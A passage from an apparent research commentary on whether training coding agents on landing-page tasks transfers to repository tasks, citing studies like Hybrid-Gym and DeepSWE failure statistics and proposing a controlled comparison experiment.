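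However, *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that agents trained to solve issues do not reliably get better at writing tests or building libraries. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) likewise finds that agents trained on issues did well on SWE-bench but poorly on a benchmark of test writing. Practicing skills that the tasks share seems to help. In *Hybrid-Gym*, training on simple exercises, such as finding a function or tracing a dependency, raised a model's SWE-bench Verified score by 25.4 points, although the model had not trained on fixing issues.

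None of these studies trained a model on landing pages, and the effect of doing so is unclear. Mehta and colleagues found that the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed runs broke no existing behaviour. Training on landing pages with many requirements might teach a model to complete all of them, which would help with failures like these. It could hardly teach the model to search a codebase or protect old behaviour, because a landing page task has no existing code to search or break.

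Researchers could test for transfer by training one copy of a model on landing pages and another on repository tasks, using the same amount of computing, and then testing both copies on both kinds of task. If the landing-page copy also improved on Pro, that would be better evidence of transfer than any leaderboard comparison, because the two copies would differ only in their training.
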